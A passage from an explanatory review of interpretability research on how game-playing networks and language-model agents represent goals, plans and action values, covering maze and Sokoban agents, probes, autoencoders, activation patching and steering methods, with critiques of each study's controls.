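A channel that responds to all four objects might not be coding them by strength at all. Networks often pack several unrelated features into one unit, and a channel could hold a blue-key feature and a gem feature that happen to overlap. A sparse autoencoder is the usual tool for separating such mixtures. It is a second network that rewrites a set of activations a as a sum of features, each with a strength fᵢ and a fixed direction dᵢ:

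a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training keeps the sum close to *a* while penalising the total strength, so that only a few features are active at once. If the channels were mixtures, the autoencoder should find separate features for the blue key, the green key and so on.

The researchers trained five autoencoders on each of layers 3a and 4a, with four times as many features as channels. With the autoencoders' reconstructed activations, the agent performed at 102% of its usual level for layer 3a and 99.6% for layer 4a. The researchers then put all four objects at the ends of different arms, set one feature or one original channel to a chosen value at a single position, and watched where the agent went. The same feature or channel could draw the agent to different objects depending on the value, so they concluded that the goals really do share channels.

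An autoencoder can reproduce activations nearly perfectly by copying the channels one by one instead of splitting them, so this check is sensible but not sufficient. With 128 features for 32 channels, it has more than enough features to do that if the penalty is weak. Counting the features active at once would reveal the copying, and so would testing the autoencoder on artificial activations made by mixing known features. Autoencoders also haven't always improved on channels in game-playing networks. In the Sokoban network, autoencoder features for actions scored on average 5.9% lower than single channels on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms.

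The researchers point out that most of the successful edits in this test also used values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. They trust the zeroing experiments more because zero is a normal value. That is reasonable, but activations that are each normal can still form an abnormal combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple setting, swapping single coordinates between natural activations will eventually produce unnatural ones.

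An unnatural combination can give the expected answer by a route the network never normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such routes into four language models. The routes stayed off for every ordinary test prompt but could switch on after an edit. Two common measures of how far an edit strays from natural activations did not help identify the edits that succeeded this way, and on one task they did worse than chance. The hardest routes to detect kept every unit within its normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, they found that at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on units outside their normal range. The problem may therefore be rare, but this check can't detect abnormal combinations of normal values.

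### Searching for a goal that has no channel of its own

The findings come from one game and one small network, and mostly from a single checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training). The gating pattern also appeared at other checkpoints, but the roles of particular channels changed, so a list of important channels may be out of date after more training.

Even if strength coding occurs only in small networks like this one, it exposes a weakness in the channel-ranking procedure described earlier. That procedure drops any channel that marks a gem about as often as cheese, on the grounds that such a channel responds to any small object. In a network whose goals share channels, this rule would discard the channels that carry the target. The procedure could also miss a channel that marks a whole stretch of corridor, because it checks whether the channel's peak or trough falls on the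 object.

A search that allows for shared channels would compare activation strengths as well as locations. The researcher would put each object in turn on the same square, leave everything else unchanged, and keep the channels whose values around that square differ reliably between objects. To test whether the network uses the difference, the researcher would then use a maze with a blue key on the left, a green key on the right and no locks, and rescale the activations around each key to the other's normal level without changing their pattern. If strength identifies the target, the agent should now go right. If it still goes left, the strengths distinguish the objects, but something else decides which key the agent goes to first.

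## A Sokoban-playing network that stores its plan in channels

In the puzzle game Sokoban, unlike in a maze, one wrong move can make a level impossible to finish, so an agent does better if it plans its moves in advance. Researchers have found these future moves in the channels of a Sokoban-playing network and explained how its weights produce them. This makes the network a good case for studying how a plan differs from the objective it serves.

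### Extra computation before the first move

In Sokoban, the player must push four boxes onto four target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square, but the player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there. The levels in these studies have 8 by 8 playable squares. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a fraction of a point for every step.

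Guez and colleagues designed the network in 2019. It has three convolutional layers, each with a memory of 32 channels that keep the layout of the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The memory carries over between moves. Training was model-free, meaning the designers supplied no game simulator or search procedure.

Because the network has a memory, researchers can give it more time to think by showing it the opening position repeatedly before letting it move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that six of these thinking steps raised the share of medium levels solved from 76.6% to 81.3%, and of hard levels from 42.8% to 49.7%.

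*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that the agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Giving it six thinking steps beforehand eliminated about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it stood still more often and the total time spent on detours hardly changed. Most of the circling therefore seems to be the agent's own way of getting more computation.

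Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested what the extra time does. They built levels in which one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor. The agent needed more thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels as the corridor got longer, from none at length 2 to three at length 14. This would be expected if information about the far box has to travel along the corridor, square by square, before it can affect the first move.

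### Probing for moves that haven't happened yet

Bush and colleagues looked for two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Both depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers had to let it finish the level before labeling the squares.

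The smallest probes read only the 32 activations at one square of one layer. A baseline probe of the same kind was trained on the raw picture of the board. Because most squares have the answer "never", the scores below are F1 scores averaged over the five answers, with a maximum of 1, instead of plain accuracies.

| Fact and area read | Raw picture | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
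| Agent's next approach, one square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent's next approach, 3×3 squares | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Next push of a box, one square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Next push of a box, 3×3 squares | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Reading nine squares instead of one helps the raw-picture probes far more than the probes on the network's activations, which suggests that the network stores its forecast for a square at that square. But the one-square baseline is too easy to beat, because one square of the picture shows only what is standing there, while the activations at that square combine information from all around it. An untrained copy of the network would be a better control. Bush and colleagues come close to this by training new probes on early training checkpoints. The probes' scores rose over the same period in which the agent began to benefit from thinking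 steps.

The plan is more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves such as "left in three steps' time". They tested for such a list with probes that predicted the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw picture, even with 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes.

### Drawing new arrows on the map

Over five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, the decoded arrows steadily became better predictors of what the agent later did. Bush and colleagues plotted the arrows and saw paths growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. Within two steps, the arrows had switched to a longer route.

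The plans also responded to changes in the level. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows shifted to a route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows changed in only three of the five published examples. The levels were handmade, so these examples don't show how often such revisions happen in ordinary play.

To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without edits, the agent always used the short route. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

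| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The network uses this information, but probe scores are a poor guide to where editing works best. The one-square probes were most accurate for box pushes in layer 2, yet the edits were most successful in layer 3. The mismatch was larger in a version with nine layers and one tick per move. There, editing the box's route worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8.

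### One channel for each direction

Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the plan without probes. They studied all 96 memory channels in another copy of the network, which had trained for longer. Many of these channels, which they call path channels, each stand for a single direction. If a channel for pushing boxes right is strongly active at a square, a box that reaches that square will go right. Path channels cover moves that may be dozens of steps away, unlike the direction channels near the output of the maze network, which cover only the mouse's next step.

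The researchers sorted the channels by hand:

| Group | What the channels track | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | The direction in which a box will leave each square | 20 |
| Agent movement | The direction in which the agent will leave each square | 10 |
| Combined path | Two or more directions together | 29 |
| Next action, at the agent's square | The agent's next move | 4 |
| Next action, across the whole board | The same move, copied to every square | 4 |
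| Entity | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others hold later moves. The network needs both because two boxes may have to pass through the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, and then the short-term channel stores it.

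Sorting channels by eye can lead researchers to see the patterns they expect, so the researchers checked their labels by predicting each channel's activations from the board layout and the agent's future moves. For box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations, compared with 21% for predictions from the current layout alone. The channels therefore carry information about the future, but the labels leave much of their activity unexplained.

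Taufeeque and colleagues then automated part of the sorting. Their program measures how well each channel separates squares where a given move will happen from squares where it won't. It tries different alignments and both signs, because many channels represent the board shifted by a square or two, and some mark a planned move with a negative value. On the original network, the program found all four whole-board next-action channels and three of the other four. Its F1 score for identifying box and agent channels was 73.7%, measured against the hand labels. It found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each of four other networks trained from different random starts.

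### How the kernels extend a path

Once the researchers knew what the channels meant, they could interpret the weights connecting them. These weights form the kernels, or filters, of a convolutional layer. A kernel three squares wide lets each square receive activation from its immediate neighbours, so a path can grow by one square each time the network applies the kernel.

Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and a target is on square 6. The box has to go right from squares 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. In a simplified version of the network, with r(x) as the activation of the "push right" channel at square x, each pass computes

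new r(x) = r(x) + a × r(x − 1) + b × r(x + 1)

The weight a extends a path forward from the box, and b extends one backward from the target. Other kernels, which read the picture, supply the starting values by activating the box's square and the square just before the target. With both weights equal to 1 and a cap of 1 on the activations, the path develops like this:

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
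|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one pass | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After two passes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A path growing only from the box would need four passes to reach square 5. The formula would also extend the path past the target, so the real network subtracts activation there, using the picture and the channels that mark targets.

A second type of kernel handles corners by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Its weights are smaller, so a path usually continues straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative activations, and the kernels that extend a path also spread these negative values back along it. This weakens the activation along the blocked stretch so that a different turn can replace it, which amounts to backtracking.

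When two routes remain, the short-term channels for different directions compete, because each strengthens itself and weakens the others at the same square. In an invented example, each channel's new value is 1.5 times its old value minus half the other's. If "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, they move to 0.65 and 0.45, then to 0.75 and 0.35. The gap doubles with every pass, so a small early lead decides the route. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes and saw one win within two steps. When they set the kernels between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

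This clean pattern appears when the researchers average many kernels together, but most individual kernels are shifted or spread over an extra square or two. The account still led to a successful fix for larger boards. The network had trained only on small boards, and on larger ones its paths faded before the two ends could meet. It could solve zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares, and multiplying the kernels that update the memory by 1.2 raised that limit to 25 by 25.

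This result is better than those from training classifiers on whole sets of weights to find goals. The researchers first worked out what the channels represented, so they knew which weights to compare.

### What the causal tests measured

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network relies on the path channels for its memory by erasing what a group of channels had stored from the previous step. The network could still recompute those channels from the current picture and the remaining channels. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%.

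The researchers then tried to redirect the agent by editing channels according to each channel's label. Over 10,000 moves, they counted how often an edit could make the agent take a different action they had chosen.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
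| Box movement, through an earlier probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, through an earlier probe | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes did worse because they also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent-movement results support this, but for box movement the margins of error overlap.

Ranking channels by causal effect can mislead anyone trying to locate goals. The next-action channels are at the top of the table because they are one step from the output. They would score highest in almost any agent, whatever its goal, and they contain only the next move.

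A separate experiment tested backtracking. In 512 levels, the researchers found places where a planned move next to a square with a negative value had lost more than half its activation in one step. When they made the negative value positive, the planned move survived in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other effects of negative values in short-term channels, such as suppressing rival directions.

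### Where is "boxes on targets"?

A plan is a set of future moves, and an objective is whatever makes the agent choose those moves over others. If someone shifts a target by three squares, the plan has to change but the objective stays the same. An agent trained to push boxes into corners could also have path channels that predict its moves just as well, so finding these channels isn't enough to identify an agent's objective.

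The eight entity channels are closer to the objective because most of them mark the targets, but this is still information about the board, like the cheese's location in channel 55 of the maze network. The targets seem to become destinations because a set of kernels starts a path beside each one and extends it backward until it meets a path from a box. On this account, the objective is built into the weights that determine where paths start, where they stop and which ones survive, rather than contained in a single place.

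Two observations by Bush and colleagues are consistent with this account. The network still drew paths from boxes to targets when they removed the agent from the board, leaving nobody to push the boxes. It also drew them on boards with five or six boxes instead of four. They infer that the goal of the search is to connect boxes to targets. In training, though, connecting every box to a target was the same as finishing the level, so these examples can't show which of the two is the goal.

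The memory-erasing test shows what the network has to remember, which is mostly the plan, so it doesn't settle how much the entity channels matter. Erasing the memory in the group of 37 channels that includes them reduced performance by only 10.5%, but targets never move, and the network can find them again in every new picture. Taufeeque and colleagues record in their informal notes on individual channels that disabling one entity channel changed the outcome in 18 of 20 levels.

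Researchers could test this account directly by writing a false target into the entity channels at an empty square. If a path grew backward from that square and the agent pushed a box there, the entity channels would be supplying the destination. Researchers could then alter the kernels that start paths beside targets so that they respond to another kind of square. If the agent pushed boxes there instead, they would have changed the objective without changing the network's representation of the board.

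### A value function of sorts

A planner normally needs a way to compare plans. In reinforcement learning this is often a value function, which estimates how much future reward a position or move will bring. The 2024 paper *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* used a probe to look for a value function in this network and did not find one. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. Its probe for the next target was also weak, and editing the network through that probe changed the agent's action as intended in only 4.6% of cases on average.

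Taufeeque and colleagues now think that the path activations resemble a value function. Targets add positive activation and obstacles add negative activation, both spread along the path, and the network chooses the path with the stronger activation. But the activations don't track reward properly, because they don't represent path length. The agent loses points with every step, so a longer path should have a lower value. The network normally chooses short paths because they connect first.

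The researchers confirmed this by giving the network a half-finished plan with two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. So the network's rule is closer to "take the path that connects first" than to "take the shortest path". The two rules usually agree in ordinary levels, much as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did in CoinRun, so the researchers needed an artificial starting state to separate them. They consider the mismatch between the network's rule and the training reward harmless.

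### Is the network a mesa-optimiser?

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimiser in 2019 for a learned system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Training is also an optimiser, and the worry is that the network it produces may search for something other than what training rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues say their network shows that mesa-optimisers exist, citing its planning process and learned value function. In a later presentation, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues more cautiously call the latter "sort of a value function".

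The case for calling this search is fairly good. The network holds competing routes at the same time, abandons ones that hit walls, and finds better plans when it has more time. The weak point is evaluation. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* defines search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. This network checks which routes are possible and then favours the one that connects first or most strongly, with built-in biases that break ties. Whether that counts as evaluating outcomes depends on how strictly one defines evaluation.

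For someone worried about hidden goals, the label matters less than whether the goal can be read from the network, but here the researchers knew the goal before they started. They also can't yet explain what makes the network switch from one box to another, or why a trivial change to the board sometimes changes the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest the network as a test case for automated interpretability. Their own program is a start, but it can find only the plan because it searches for channels that predict future moves. To recover the objective, a program would also have to find the kernels that start paths at targets, without anyone specifying in advance that targets matter.

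## Reading goals and action values in language-model agents

The networks in the maze, Heist and Sokoban studies had each learned a single game. A language model usually gets its goal from the prompt, so it has to find the goal in the text and then choose a move. Two studies from 2026 examined language models doing this. One tested whether the goal's location can be read from the model's activations, and the other tested whether the value of each available move can be read from them too.

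### Moving through a grid of text

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight language model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At every step, the prompt showed the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square: A for the agent, G for the goal and # for a wall. The model replied with up, down, left or right. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, and from open rooms to mazes without loops.

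The model chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was moving toward the goal and not, say, toward a particular corner.

Other objects could also influence the model's moves, though. In mazes with a key but no door, the key was useless, but the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys in games are worth having, which would mean that a habit from training can interfere with pursuing the goal in the prompt.

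### Asking about one square at a time

To find out where the model represents the goal, the researchers recorded the residual stream at three tokens just before the reasoning starts and at three tokens just after it ends. These tokens separate the parts of a conversation and contain nothing about the grid, so any information about the grid at these tokens must have come from elsewhere in the prompt.

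The probe takes an activation vector h and the coordinates (x, y) of one square, and labels that square as agent, goal, wall, open, or padding (for positions outside a small grid). To map an 11×11 grid, the researchers run the probe with the same h on each of the 121 squares. They call the result a cognitive map.

They trained probes on an early, a middle and a late layer (7, 15 and 23). On 11×11 grids, the maps from layer 15 were the most accurate. Layer 7 already contained information about the goal, but its maps showed the positions of the goal and the agent less precisely. Both positions were also harder to decode from layer 23 than from layer 15.

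A probe with a hidden layer labelled 75.7% of squares correctly on 11×11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. (Arghal and colleagues give 74.7% and 31.6% on their conference poster.) They conclude that the model encodes the grid non-linearly.

That doesn't follow, because this kind of linear probe could not have drawn the map anyway. For each label c, it computes

score(c) = w_c · h + a_c × x + b_c × y + d_c

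Within one grid, h is the same for every square, so each label's score is a linear function of the square's coordinates. Choosing the highest of the five scores divides the grid into at most five convex regions, one for each label. These grids have walls along all four sides, and a convex region that includes all four sides includes the whole grid. The linear probe therefore can't label all the outer walls as walls without giving every square inside them the same label. A hidden layer removes this restriction because it lets the probe combine the activations with the coordinates.

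A fairer test is to train a separate linear output for each square. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this with the same model on 5×5 grids in *Represented but Not Used*. Their probes labelled 96.3% of squares correctly, compared with about 61% for always guessing a square's most common label. Their grids were smaller and their prompts listed the known squares by coordinates, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Still, their result shows that a linear probe can recover a map from this model.

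The 75.7% accuracy also needs a baseline. On an 11×11 grid, the outer wall takes up 40 of the 121 squares, and a non-linear probe can label those from their coordinates alone, given the grid's size. Arghal and colleagues do not report a control in which the probe receives activations from a different grid of the same size, which would show how much of its accuracy comes from the coordinates.

### A goal spread over several squares

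The probe usually finds the goal, but it also labels several other squares as goals. Recall is the share of real goal squares that the probe labels as goals, and precision is the share of its goal labels that are correct. On 11×11 grids, recall was 83% and precision was 15%. Each grid has only one goal, so the probe labelled an average of about 5.5 squares per grid as goals (0.83 / 0.15). On 15×15 grids, recall was 87% and precision was 7%, so the average was about 12 squares.

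The extra squares were near the real goal. When the researchers limited the probe to a single square, that square was on average less than two steps from the goal, even on the largest grids.

Some of this blur probably comes from the probe's training data, which repeated the rare goal squares until they appeared as often as the most common label. If a grid has 50 open squares and one goal, a probe trained on equal numbers of both will label a square "goal" rather than "open" whenever its real chance of being the goal is above about 2%. The probe could therefore label a patch of squares as goals even if the model records the goal's position fairly precisely.

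Overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model reasoned. Recall for the goal fell from 83% to 56% and precision from 15% to 4%, while recall for walls stayed at 68%. But the model's next move became easier to predict. A separate probe, trained to predict the next ten moves, got the first one right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it. For sequences of five moves or more, activations from before the reasoning worked better, though the probe still got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time.

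Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts these activations from representing the surroundings to selecting the next move. A similar shift occurs across the layers of the maze network, where the middle layers encode the cheese's location and the last convolutional layer has channels for directions. The language model still has access to the full map, however, because the whole grid remains in its prompt.

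### Errors that make sense on the decoded map

If the model has an inaccurate picture of the grid, a bad move could still be a sensible attempt to reach the goal. To test this, the researchers decoded a map at every step, took the most likely squares for the agent and the goal, and worked out the best moves on that map.

Suppose the agent is two squares to the left of the goal in an open room. The only best move is to go right. If the decoded map puts the goal one row too low, going down is as good as going right on that map. A model that goes down has then made a correct move according to the decoded map, even though the move is an error on the real grid.

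Across the five grid sizes, an average of 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is plausible, but a wrong move can also fit an inaccurate map by luck. In an open room, two of the four moves are optimal whenever the goal is in a different row and column from the agent, while in a maze without loops only one is. The share of explained errors follows the same pattern, falling from 88.4% in the sparsest grids that produced any errors to 37.4% in the mazes. Comparing the moves with maps decoded from unrelated steps would show how many errors a wrong map explains by chance.

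The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the model were acting on the decoded map. On 11×11 grids, 84.1% of moves were optimal on the real grid and 77.3% on the decoded one. The gap almost vanished on the largest grids but never reversed. Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the real grid, in 86.6% of cases on 7×7 grids and 61.1% on 15×15 grids.

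Arghal and colleagues reply that choosing one square for the goal discards the uncertainty in the map. When they allowed up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps explained more of the moves than the real grid did. But each extra candidate lets more moves count as correct, so the share of moves explained would rise for almost any map.

### Patching one layer or all of them

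The researchers then tested whether changing the activations changes the move. They made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, and kept only the pairs in which no move was best in both grids and the model chose correctly in each. They ran the model on one grid and replaced some of its activations with those from its run on the other.

They patched all the grid's tokens, only the tokens of the changed squares, or the markers before or after the reasoning. Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone never changed the move in 456 runs. Patching all the layers together changed it, but only at the grid's tokens or the token just before the answer. As a check, they patched between grids that called for the same move, and the answer stayed the same in all 144 runs.

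Architecture accounts for much of the contrast with the maze network, where editing one number in one layer redirected the mouse. There, everything the later layers receive passes through the edited layer. In a transformer, later tokens can copy information from earlier ones in every layer. If a researcher patches the goal's square at layer 15, later tokens still have whatever they copied from that square in earlier layers. Patching the grid's tokens in every layer avoids this, but it is nearly the same as giving the model the other grid as input, so it doesn't narrow down where the network represents the goal. Patching bands of neighbouring layers would be a sensible next step.

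Information about the move can also survive a patch in the written reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same model on a 9×9 grid with a key and a locked door. They gave it the grid from one decision and part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the transplanted reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move on that grid, depending on how much of the reasoning they transplanted.

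Adding just one sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct usually changed its preferred move. This happened 62.5% of the time even when the model was already at least 95% sure of the move it would eventually make. By comparison, replacing all the activations in one layer over the last 12 reasoning tokens redirected the model as intended in at most 20.8% of cases. By this stage, much of what determines the move seems to be in the text.

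### The value of a move

To choose a move, an agent has to know where the goal is and also compare its options by their action values, meaning the future reward it can expect after taking each one. Luo and colleagues looked for these values in GPT-OSS-20B and in the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

Their first task was a 5×5 grid in which the agent can see only the four neighbouring squares. The prompt lists every square the agent has seen so far. The researchers define the value of a move as

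V(s, a) = −(steps from the square after move *a* to the goal)

An action's value is minus the number of steps left to the goal after taking it, counted along the shortest path on the map known so far, with unseen squares treated as free. In one example, the agent is at (1, 1), the goal is at (1, 4), and an obstacle is directly above the agent at (1, 2). Going left or right leaves four steps, so each has a value of −4. Going down leaves six, so its value is −6.

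The second task was WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent searches for a product that fits a written request and buys it. The reward, from 0 to 1, depends on how well the purchase matches the request. No formula gives the value of clicking on a product, so the researchers estimated it. They let the model click, sampled 40 continuations under its own policy, and averaged the rewards:

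Q(s, a) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R₄₀) / 40

This value measures how well this particular model would do after the click, including any mistakes it would then make, so it is a different kind of value from the one in the grid.

For the grid, a linear probe predicted the values of all four moves from the activations at the last token of the prompt. For the shop, a linear probe compared the activations at two products' names in the list of available clicks and predicted which product had the higher value. The researchers trained these probes on every layer, using only activations from before the model wrote anything.

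Luo and colleagues compared the probes with two simple rules. The rule in the grid was to minimise the distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and the rule in the shop was to choose the product whose description shared the most distinctive words with the request. The probes became accurate well before the final layer, and in the grid they often ranked the moves correctly where an obstacle made the distance rule wrong. In the shop, the word-matching rule already worked well.

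### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

Luo and colleagues then compared the best option according to the probe with the option the model preferred. The table gives the percentage of decisions in each category.

| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6 | 58.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
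| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Shop, Qwen 7B | 40.4 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5 | 39.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| Shop, Qwen 32B | 40.4 | 39.8 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

In the grid, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34.2% to 58.3% of decisions, while the reverse almost never happened. Luo and colleagues call this a value-policy dissociation, meaning that the model represents which action is better but doesn't reliably choose it. In the shop, the models chose the better product only 49% to 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

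### Natural Value Transport

If the values are in the activations, changing the activations might change the model's choice. Luo and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's direction just far enough for the probe to read the desired value, but this had little effect on the model's preferences in any layer.

They had more success with a method they call Natural Value Transport. A probe learns to predict values from activations, while this method learns how activations change when values change. Each training example is a pair of situations with a difference in value, Δv, and a difference in activations, Δh. The method finds the matrix B that minimises

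Σ wᵢ × ‖Δhᵢ − B Δvᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖²

where wᵢ is the weight of example *i* and λ penalises large entries in B. For the shop, each example compares two products on the same page, so Δv is a single number. With equal weights, the solution is then

B = (Σ Δvᵢ × Δhᵢ) / (Σ Δvᵢ² + λ)

This is close to an average of the activation differences, with more weight on pairs that differ more in value. For the grid, each example compares two prompts that differ only in whether one square is free or blocked. The researchers take the four numbers in Δv, one for each move, from the probe. To steer the model towards a chosen change in value δv, they add α × B δv to the activations, where α sets the strength.

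Extending the earlier invented example shows why this can work better than pushing along the probe's direction. In that example, the best probe subtracted a channel of pure interference from one that held the signal plus the same interference. Suppose the signal is now the value of a move, a third channel tracks that value less exactly, and the model's choice depends only on the third channel. The probe gives that channel no weight, so pushing along the probe's direction doesn't affect the choice. Natural Value Transport also shifts the third channel, because that channel rises with the value, and this changes the choice.

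To compare the methods, the researchers increased α in steps and measured how fast the model's preference moved towards the action the probe favoured. Natural Value Transport had its most consistent effects in the later layers. An edit of the same size along the probe's direction worked in some layers, but the pattern was not stable across tasks. Random directions, and versions of the method with scrambled training pairs or scrambled coordinates, did not consistently reproduce the effect in the later layers, so the direction of the edit matters as well as its size.

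But these controls don't establish that the late edits act on value. By the later layers, the activations at the last token probably also reflect which move the model favours. If blocking a square weakens the model's preference for going up, the difference in activations between the two prompts includes that change, and B will copy it. The edit could then push the model directly towards a move, as the next-action channels do in the Sokoban network. Fitting the same regression to changes in the model's preferences and checking whether it produces the same directions would help distinguish the two explanations.

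### Guiding the agent while it acts

Luo and colleagues built a controller that, at each decision, uses the probe to pick the better action and Natural Value Transport to push the model towards it. The scores below are success rates for the grid and average rewards for the shop.

| Task and model | Unsteered | Steered | Layer read | Layer edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 0.140 | 0.300 | 19 | 21 |
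| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.580 | 0.640 | 17 | 20 |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 0.590 | 0.680 | 51 | 50 |
| Shop, Qwen 7B | 0.473 | 0.501 | 17 | 21 |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 | 0.458 | 17 | 15 |
| Shop, Qwen 32B | 0.358 | 0.452 | 36 | 51 |

Qwen 32B gained the most in the shop, where its average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452 over 454 tasks. The best layer to read always differed from the best layer to edit, and for Qwen 32B in the shop they were 15 layers apart. Each model was tested on only 100 mazes in the grid, so the gain for GPT-OSS-20B was six more successes and could be due to chance.

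These gains show that the controller is useful, but they are weaker evidence of what the models represent. The grid probe was trained on values from a shortest-path calculation and ranked a best move first at least about 98% of the time. Giving the model such accurate advice should help, whatever its source. The controller also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the board with the probe's highest-ranked valid move, which may account for some of the improvement in the grid. A good comparison would steer the model with the same edits but let the simple distance rule or the word-matching rule choose the action.

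### Could the probe be working out the values itself?

The "represented" part of "represented but not used" is harder to establish than the probe's accuracy suggests. The grid prompt gives the agent's position, the goal's position and whether each neighbouring square is blocked. If the activations carry those facts, a linear probe may be able to combine them into a ranking that the model never computed.

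For example, let the agent be at (aₓ, a_y) and the goal at (gₓ, g_y), and score the moves like this:

- up: g_y − a_y, minus 10 if the square above is blocked
- down: a_y − g_y, minus 10 if the square below is blocked
- right: gₓ − aₓ, minus 10 if the square to the right is blocked
- left: aₓ − gₓ, minus 10 if the square to the left is blocked

Each score is a weighted sum of facts in the prompt. On a grid without obstacles, the highest-scoring move is always a best move. In the earlier example, with the agent at (1, 1), the goal at (1, 4) and an obstacle directly above the agent, the scores are −7 for up, −3 for down and 0 for left and right. The formula picks a correct detour without finding a path. It would fail in mazes that require planning further ahead, but a shortcut like this could partly explain the probe's high accuracy.

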